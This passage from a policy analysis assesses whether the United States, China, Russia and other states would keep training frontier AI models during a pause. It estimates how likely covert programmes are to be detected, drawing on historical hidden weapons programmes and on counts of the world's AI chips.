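That is a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but well below 10^27, where the loosest proposals begin to forbid training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training Grok 4, one of the leading models of mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26. If better algorithms still cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a laboratory that knew the companies' latest methods could now match Grok 4 with about a fifth as much. So El Capitan could, in theory, produce something like a leading model from a year and a half ago, but it would have to stop simulating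 nuclear weapons, its main use, for three months.

The department may later have a larger computer, Solstice, which it announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and, on the same assumptions, could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The leading companies already had clusters of roughly that size when the department announced it, and they have built bigger ones since.

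The US government would probably find it harder to get skilled engineers than chips. Most of the engineers who know how to train a leading model work for a few companies, at salaries that no civil servant earns. If the companies stopped and their staff stayed where they were, the government would probably be at least a year behind the best existing models. If it could hire those engineers and use the companies' data centres, it could continue from roughly where the companies had stopped, perhaps within months. It already has some of their finished models. In 2025 OpenAI installed one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that now runs on a classified network.

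An assessor should therefore check what happened to the companies' chips and staff, because the government could use them if a halt left them idle.

### Why Beijing would suspect a classified programme

There is no public evidence that the US government is secretly training a leading model of its own. That would do little to reassure a Chinese analyst, for the same reasons that the lack of evidence about China does little to reassure Washington. The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in 2024 and published almost nothing about where the money went, so a programme costing several billion dollars a year could be hidden in that budget. The United States also has plenty of the best chips, unlike China.

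American officials have also made statements that Beijing can quote. The order creating the Genesis Mission compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had gone further in 2024, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop general AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters after his November trip to China that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. A leader who believed that would have a reason to cheat on a pause.

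In July some Chinese commentators argued that the Trump administration had proposed talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They would probably be even more suspicious of an American offer to stop developing AI.

Washington could address some doubts about whether it would comply. The easiest step would be to list the Energy Department's large computers and let Chinese experts check what runs on those at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which are used mostly for unclassified science. The government could also account for the chips that federal agencies and their contractors have bought. Congress could ban public spending, including from the secret part of the budget, on training runs above the agreed threshold. Beijing couldn't check the secret accounts, but the law would give American officials and engineers who discovered a breach legal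 grounds to report it.

None of these steps would cover the weapons laboratories or the intelligence agencies, where Beijing would expect to find a secret programme. Opening them to inspection would be much more convincing, but any US president would find it much harder to accept. China's leaders would face the same choice over the PLA's computers, so neither side is likely to allow inspections first.

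### What Washington says about slowing down

In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said that America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump took a similar line throughout September. Before Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). China's position was somewhat different, because Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Two days later Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree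 to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump's tone changed in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that at the summit he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it". VOA also quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" it.

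These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means rules about safety testing or military use. They are hard to reconcile with a pause, which would by definition control AI development and would lower the value of companies whose share prices assume rapid progress. Trump's November remarks make a limited safety agreement more likely but are only weak evidence that he would accept a halt.

The administration has asked less of its own companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that in early December the firms that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. They might make training safer, but they don't slow it, and China has no part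 in checking them.

### What the two governments have agreed

The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which officials will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan, 2026, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

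Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the speech contained no commitment to slow development.

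Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two descriptions he gave of it. In one, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second is far weaker, because it would let a machine choose individual targets once an officer had approved the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether the understanding would allow this and finds that Washington has not answered.

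No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's and does not mention military operations. In it, Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Beijing may have chosen to publish less, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like an agreement. Xi and President Biden agreed on something similar in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

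None of this limits AI development or provides for verification. An army could train a model a thousand times larger than today's and still comply with the Shenzhen understanding, as long as a person approved its operations. Outsiders could hardly check even that, since satellite images can't show whether an officer read a recommendation before accepting it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

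The dialogue could still be useful in a later pause. If the two countries tested models in the same way, they could more easily agree on which ones were too dangerous to build, and the incident channel would let them raise suspicions before acting on them. But progress is slow even on simpler matters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in early December their armed forces were still negotiating an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had revealed after the September summit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

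Washington is meanwhile trying to widen its lead. The Commerce Department's November rule against remote use of chips, which also tightened export controls, came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore runs both the safety talks and the effort to deprive China of computing power. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which seems a fair description of American policy.

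If American AI companies chose to stop, the present administration would probably press them to restart or pay someone else to do the work. A probability of 80 per cent or more that the United States would continue seems reasonable, and most of that activity would be open. If Beijing offered a mutual halt, the chance that Trump would accept before his term ends in January 2029 might be 10 to 40 per cent. This is lower than the range for China, mainly because the United States is ahead and has more to lose from a cap on training.

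A serious accident or action by Congress could quickly raise the chance that the United States would pause AI development. Some members of Congress already want a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA.

### Russia's ambitions and its computers

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Russia has opposed limits on military AI ever since. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. There is little reason to think Russia would stop developing AI because Western companies had.

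The war in Ukraine has given Russia's army a motive to develop military AI and practice in using it. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find targets by itself using a small Nvidia computer. Ukrainian investigators have found similar parts in newer versions of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. These weapons run small models that need little computation to train, so they could become much deadlier without coming near most of the proposed thresholds for training computation. Although they are strong evidence of Russia's intentions, they are very little evidence of whether it could build a leading model.

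That ability is poor. Yandex, a Russian internet company, built the country's fastest known AI computer in 2021 with about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The government's AI strategy, revised in 2024, aims for a national total of one exaflop (10^18 operations per second) by 2030. That is about 1,000 H100-equivalents if the planners meant the 16-bit format, or closer to 15,000 if they meant the much more precise format that scientists use. Either would be small for a single American company.

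Russia can't easily buy advanced chips. Western export controls have forced it to rely on smugglers and middlemen since 2022, and its own factories make chips many generations old. Its developers increasingly build on foreign models instead. T-Bank, a large private bank, based its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind the GigaChat models, to work more closely with China on AI.

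How much Russia matters to a pause depends on the compute limit. At a third of its top speed, the Yandex machine would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, just over Scher and colleagues' limit. At that rate it would need almost two years to reach 10^25 and nearly two centuries to reach 10^27. Russia could therefore break a strict agreement with a computer it built five years ago, but under a loose one it would mostly be a risk because it could steal from, buy from or work with someone better equipped.

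### States with money or chips

The Gulf states could obtain the most computing power. In November 2025 the United States agreed to let G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. With those chips, either company could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, twice as much as El Capitan. Both companies have close ties to their governments, but they depend on American chips, licences and partners, so the United States could stop their growth fairly easily if it wanted to maintain a pause.

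India has subsidised more than 38,000 AI chips, spread among many private providers, for its researchers and start-ups. It wants models that work in Indian languages and don't depend on foreigners. A global ban would interfere with that plan, although India could meet many of its needs by adapting existing models.

Military demand is strongest in Israel. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit also relied on Microsoft for storage and AI services until the company cut off some of them that September. Israel has the engineers for a secret programme, but no publicly known state computer that could train a leading model.

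France and Britain would probably both join a pause led by the United States, though France would probably complain more. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and its defence ministry runs a classified supercomputer for AI. Britain's largest public machine, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and could perform roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Google, an American company, owns DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory in London, so the British government would need Google's consent or a law to use it.

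### Hosting another state's work

A country with few engineers could still help another state develop AI by hosting data centres for it. Chinese companies already rely on chips in other countries, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed to finance a huge data centre campus in France. During a pause, a state outside the agreement could sell computing power to one that had signed it. China might suspect Britain or Israel of doing this for the United States, and the United States might suspect Russia of doing it for China.

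The arrangement has drawbacks for a government that wants secrecy. The host learns what is happening and can demand something in return for its silence, and its employees may talk. The programme also needs chips, and the supplier may ask where they went. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. KJZZ's report of the remark doesn't explain how he would enforce this, and it seems inconsistent with the Gulf projects his government approved. If he meant it, fewer countries would be able to host a large programme, and more of the world's best chips would be in the United States, which would be unlikely to reassure Beijing.

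### Comparing the states

The entries on will are judgements about a pause that binds only Western companies. The sizes of training runs assume 90 days at a third of top speed, on either the largest suitable machines publicly known or the chips that the US government had licensed by the end of 2025. China's entry also takes account of the national network of eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters that *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes. A state that depends heavily on private developers would stop when they did, unless it could take over their chips and staff.

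| State | Will to continue | Means | Dependence on commercial developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High under Trump | About 10^26 FLOP on El Capitan, and far more with the companies' data centres | High, but the law gives the president power over them |
| China | Very high | State laboratories, a national network of data centres and large new Huawei machines, but fewer of the best chips | High, but the state has strong control over them |
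| Russia | Very high, especially for weapons | About 10^24 FLOP | High, partly on Chinese models |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Moderate, mostly for economic reasons | About 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, if they received all the licensed chips | Very high, on American suppliers and partners |
| Israel | High for military uses, uncertain for leading models | Skilled engineers, but no large state computer publicly known | High |
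| India | Moderate | More than 38,000 subsidised chips, spread among many providers | High |
| France | Moderate | A classified military machine of modest size | High, mainly on Mistral |
| United Kingdom | Low if Washington supported the pause | About 10^25 FLOP on Isambard-AI | High, mainly on American-owned companies |

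## What past secret weapons programmes show about cheating and detection

Several governments have a motive to keep developing AI in secret during a pause, and some of the means. No state has yet hidden AI development from a treaty partner, so the best evidence on whether one would escape detection comes from governments that hid weapons programmes. An assessor can use their record to make a starting estimate, then adjust it for the ways AI differs from nuclear and biological weapons.

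In many of these cases, outsiders suspected cheating years before they could prove it. "Time to detection" here means the time from the start of the forbidden work, or from the promise not to do it if that came later, until a foreign government had strong evidence of the work.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or produce germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Britain's draft had provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed those provisions, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). The Soviet Union claimed to have no such weapons while it was starting a second, larger programme, this time using genetic engineering.

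Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded the leadership, seems to have seen weapons as a way to get money for a neglected science. The KGB also told scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The American government may have encouraged that belief. The University of Maryland presentation describes an American deception effort, which ended in 1971, to persuade Moscow that a covert programme continued, but no available Politburo document mentions it.

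Much of the work took place inside civilian science. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes a programme that used nearly 50 institutes and factories in addition to five military laboratories. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation, and about 15 per cent of its institutes' work actually was civilian. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive.

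In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified files, American analysts then went back to their satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found evidence they hadn't recognised as significant: roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister.

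Moscow blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat. The CIA didn't believe this, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist the agency had consulted, found the explanation plausible and defended it before the Senate in 1989. He changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, when he saw autopsy slides and mapped the victims along the path of the wind.

Defectors revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to the West in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. The work continued after Pasechnik's testimony. Britain and the United States complained privately in 1990, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied the accusation. President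 Yeltsin admitted the breach only in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

### Iraq, missed and then imagined

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Davis and Kay, who both joined inspection teams after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq's secret programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion in the decade to 1991.

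IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre twice a year throughout the country's secret weapons programme. But the buildings they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The agency could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it never did, and no government gave it a reason to.

Foreign experts had also looked for the wrong technology. Iraq had chosen an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. One plant, at Tarmiya, cost $2–3 billion and at full capacity could have enriched enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Analysts noticed it during the Gulf War but took it for a centrifuge or missile plant.

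After losing the war, Iraq had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. Its first declaration left out the enrichment plants, according to an IAEA text reproduced by FAS. In May 1991, while the first inspection team was in the country, an Iraqi engineer fled and described the electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs and moving them. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp, where two of them climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased and photographed the convoy, and Iraq declared its enrichment programmes the following month.

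Eleven years later, in 2002, the same agencies made the opposite mistake. They concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, mainly because it was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of them wrongly thought were for centrifuges. The presidential commission on the failure reported this finding, reprinted in OnTheIssues (2005), and called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Because analysts had missed a programme before, they were ready to believe they had found one. Laurence Silberman, the commission's co-chairman, blamed assumptions from 1991 and a lack of new information, RFE/RL reported.

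UN inspectors did better. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and, according to the Arms Control Association, found no evidence of "concerted efforts to restart" the programme after 1991.

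### Iran, Syria and North Korea

Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985 without telling the IAEA. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz, which American intelligence reportedly already knew about. Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz quietly may have been lawful, though its earlier unreported experiments with uranium were not. By August 2002 the enrichment programme had gone unexposed for 17 years, but the plant had been hidden for only about two.

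The West found Iran's next enrichment plant sooner. Iran probably began building Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, in about 2006. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that foreign intelligence agencies knew. The American, British and French leaders exposed the site a few days later, before it had enriched any uranium.

Iran's research on the weapon itself left far fewer visible signs. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) reported that when the IAEA set out its evidence in November 2011, it relied on material from ten governments and on a foreign scientist who had worked in the programme. Most of the weapon research had ended eight years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that monitors concentrate on uranium and plutonium instead because producing them takes large plants or gives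 off detectable emissions, while a team can design and assemble a weapon in small laboratories.

Syria started building a reactor in the desert at Al Kibar in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had seen the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor under construction, and it bombed the site that September, before the IAEA knew about the reactor.

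In North Korea, the inspectors themselves found the breach. In 1992 the country let them in and said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis of samples from the site soon showed that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without signing anything. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 further tests, including the largest explosion ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, and Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists about it in July, while his diplomats were still negotiating, but Western intelligence gave President Kennedy no clear warning.

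The preparations didn't break the moratorium, which covered only explosions. A pause that stopped training runs but left the chips, staff and code in place would have the same weakness. It would also do the most harm to the side that had taken it more seriously. The Americans had prepared less, and they didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

They had not been entirely idle, though. During the moratorium, Los Alamos carried out 35 small experiments with nuclear material, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these didn't count as tests and kept them secret for more than 25 years. Governments on both sides worked close to the limits of what the rules allowed.

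### Where verification worked

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within four years they had destroyed almost 2,700 while each other's inspectors watched. For 13 years each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed some of the containers leaving the factory.

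Even this agreement did not work perfectly. Moscow had secretly given banned missiles to three allies before signing, which came to light when East Germany revealed its own in 1990. The inspections ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008, and American officials confronted Moscow about it in 2013. Russia denied the breach, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

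Treaties on longer-range missiles have relied heavily on satellites to check compliance. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that these treaties, from the first in 1972 to New START in 2010, have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which include satellites. Satellites are well suited to finding large objects. In 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about four years after construction began. A related treaty forbade a radar there, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

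The Soviet record in the 1970s suggests that the prospect of getting caught made a difference to compliance. The same leaders who cheated on a biological weapons treaty with no verification largely kept to the limits on missile launchers, which satellites could count. The comparison is imperfect, because they also wanted the launcher limits more. Sceptics can reasonably argue that governments accept inspectors mainly where they already intend to comply, so inspections deserve little of the credit, but the Soviet case is some evidence against this.

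### A starting estimate

| Case | Time to detection | First sign | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years (1975–89) | Émigré reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Pasechnik's defection |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 9 years (1982–91) | Post-war inspections and a defector | Photographs of the convoy |
| Iran's enrichment programme | 17 years (1985–2002), or 2 for Natanz alone | Foreign intelligence and an exile group | IAEA visits in 2003 |
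| Fordow | About 3 years (2006–09) | Foreign intelligence, by methods still mostly secret | Iran's own admission |
| Al Kibar | About 6 years (2001–07) | Satellite images that nobody could explain | Photographs from inside |
| North Korea's plutonium | About 3 years (1989–92) | Laboratory analysis of samples | The same analysis |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years (1979–83) | Satellite images | Soviet admission |
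| Russia's cruise missile | About 5 years (2008–13) | American intelligence | Disputed by Russia |
| Soviet preparations to resume testing | Not detected in time | Moscow's announcement | The explosions |

The first eight cases add up to 61 years of hidden work and eight detections, or about 13 per cent a year. If that rate held steady, the chance of detecting a programme within two years would be

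1 − (1 − 0.13)^2 ≈ 0.24.

This figure is very rough. Counting Iran's time only from the construction of Natanz raises the yearly rate to 17 per cent. The sample is also tiny and includes only programmes that somebody eventually found. Adding two hypothetical programmes that each went undiscovered for ten years lowers the rate to 10 per cent. Across that range, the chance of discovery within two years is between about a fifth and a third.

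Successfully concealed programmes are hard to count. South Africa built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). It had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not breach it. But a government that did the same under a treaty and then kept quiet might never appear in a table like this one. Programmes that governments considered and dropped for fear of discovery are also missing, which makes detection look less useful than it is.

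### People, sensors and false alarms

Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar because a radar that size looks like nothing else. They also photographed Tarmiya and Al Kibar, but analysts needed an insider or a photograph taken inside to learn what those buildings were for. In the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme, people supplied both the first sign and the best evidence. These cases are no reason to prefer one kind of source over the other, because sensors were good at showing that something was there and insiders at explaining what it was.

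Missing information can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked in Western journals for reactions to his discovery about nuclear fission. He found that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb. This method would work less well on American AI companies, which already publish little about how they train their best models. A sudden silence from Chinese developers, who publish much more, would be more informative.

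Outside observers have wrongly suspected cheating as well as missed real cheating, sometimes within the same dispute. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, but later investigations did not support the charge. Meselson had helped to discredit it, which probably made him readier to doubt the true accusation about Sverdlovsk. In 1998 American analysts suspected that tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea held a secret nuclear site, but American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found them empty.

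Access for inspectors protects honest states as well as exposing dishonest ones. Inspectors settled that false alarm within a year, and in 2003 they were close to settling another. The Soviet leadership had no way to inspect American laboratories in the 1970s, so its security service could go on telling scientists that the Americans were cheating, whatever the leadership privately believed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

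The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Only a handful of companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, can make advanced ones, much as few plants can enrich uranium. A large training run needs thousands of these chips, in buildings that use a lot of power. An inspectorate could track the chips as the IAEA tracks uranium, but it would see much less of the other parts of AI development.

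Monitoring would detect very little of the research. Scher cites Barnett's estimate that about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is half the amount his earlier draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Some ideas work only at large scale, so researchers would still need bigger machines to test them, but much AI research is more like weapon design in a small laboratory than like uranium enrichment.

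The comparison with past weapons programmes fails in one respect, because AI models can be copied. American inspectors who watched a Soviet missile being destroyed knew that there was one fewer, but a government can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk. A spy could also steal a finished model, which would have been impossible with a uranium enrichment plant like Iraq's at Tarmiya.

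Commercial and military AI use the same chips and often the same code, so biological weapons are a closer precedent than nuclear weapons. Biopreparat's fermenters could have been used in a vaccine factory. Even after Meselson accepted that the anthrax came from a military site, he thought the amount might have been small enough for permitted defensive research. The X-ray machine outside the Soviet missile factory could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones because they differed inside. Inspectors may find no such difference between chips training a new model and chips running an old one.

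Future programmes may also have fewer people who could expose them. Iraq's programme employed 27,000 people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI, and he expects AI systems to take over much of their work within several years. If insiders were the best source in the past, automation will make secret programmes harder to detect than the historical detection rate suggests. For now, though, a large secret project would still need many engineers, most of whom have former colleagues abroad.

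Some differences favour the inspectors. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and Fordow was discovered much sooner than Iraq's programme, partly because so many agencies were already watching Iran. Allison and Herzog note that monitoring tends to improve in bursts after failures like the one in Iraq. During a pause, China and the United States would watch each other at least as closely as those agencies watched Iran, and they could agree from the start on the inspection powers that the IAEA lacked before 1991.

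The hardest problem is detecting cheating in time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to give warning before a cheat gains a meaningful advantage. That is difficult when the forbidden step is short, as it was in Iraq in 1990. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to extract bomb material from reactor fuel that inspectors checked every six months, and it planned to finish the first part by April 1991. An IAEA document calls this a "readily detectable violation", but the plan depended on speed rather than secrecy. Delays and then American bombing stopped the programme.

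A training run might also take only a few months. At a detection rate of 13 per cent a year, the chance of detecting a programme within six months is about 7 per cent. That figure is too low for a state that starts from nothing, because the state would first have to gather chips, find power and recruit staff, and others could notice any of these. It may be about right for a state that already has a hidden stock of chips when the pause begins.

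## Counting chips to estimate how large a hidden programme could be

A government that already had a hidden stock of chips when a pause began would have the best chance of finishing a forbidden training run before anyone noticed. Nobody can count hidden chips directly, but an assessor can set a ceiling on them by subtraction:

chips that could be hidden = chips made or imported − chips that somebody has located or traced.

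The result is an upper limit because most chips that outsiders have lost track of are probably doing ordinary commercial work. It is also uncertain because both figures on the right are large, so a small percentage error in either can amount to more chips than a secret programme would use.

### Why count chips instead of looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a government that cheats may not need a large one. Training methods increasingly let several data centres work on one model, so a government could split a forbidden training run across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Chips are also more directly tied than data centres to what the agreement restricts, and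 they come from very few suppliers.

TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They don't think anyone can currently build a covert factory for leading chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

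China is the main gap in this argument, because SMIC makes Huawei's chips without ASML's best machines and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to see SMIC's records. Chinese output is small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. But even 4 per cent of Nvidia's output is probably several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year, so inspectors couldn't ignore Chinese factories.

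If tracking worked from the first day of a pause, a hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would only have to search for chips that already existed.

### The world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

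These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch estimates the world total at about 20 million in that unit. The difference between H100-equivalents and physical chips matters because Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910B as about a third of one.

Most of the traced chips belong to five American companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 3.36 million chips not traced to these companies include those owned by dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects in countries such as Canada and France, and Tesla, which reported having 120,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit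 on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This limit is less firm than it looks. An American assessor worried about China can't treat the 1.12 million as accounted for, because Epoch attributes them to Chinese customers without saying which companies have them. Most of the smuggled chips in China are probably among the 3.36 million, since smugglers seem to get chips mainly through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

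The total is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting sales explains that Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, so the analysts divide its revenue by estimated prices. For most of these figures, the true number could plausibly be 1.5 times higher or lower (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*). One check came when Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped three million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, by October 2025. Epoch's model had estimated 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, which is more than Koopmanschap and Barten's limit on a hidden cluster.

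An official inspectorate could make a much better estimate, because it could demand shipping records from Nvidia and TSMC instead of working backwards from revenue. It would still have to allow for the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. The other four million were in transit or awaiting installation, when chips are hardest to locate.

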